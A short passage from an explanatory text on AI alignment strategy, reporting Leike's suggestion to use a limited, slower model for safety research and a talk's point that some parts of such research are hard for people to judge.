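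Leike later suggested using a limited model for AI safety research, where it wouldn't have to compete for customers. It could be slow and expensive, and would need to outperform people in only a few fields. But someone would still have to judge its research. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* points out that some parts of this research are easier to judge than others. Mistakes in the parts that are hard to judge could be especially damaging, because developers would use the results to build the next model.
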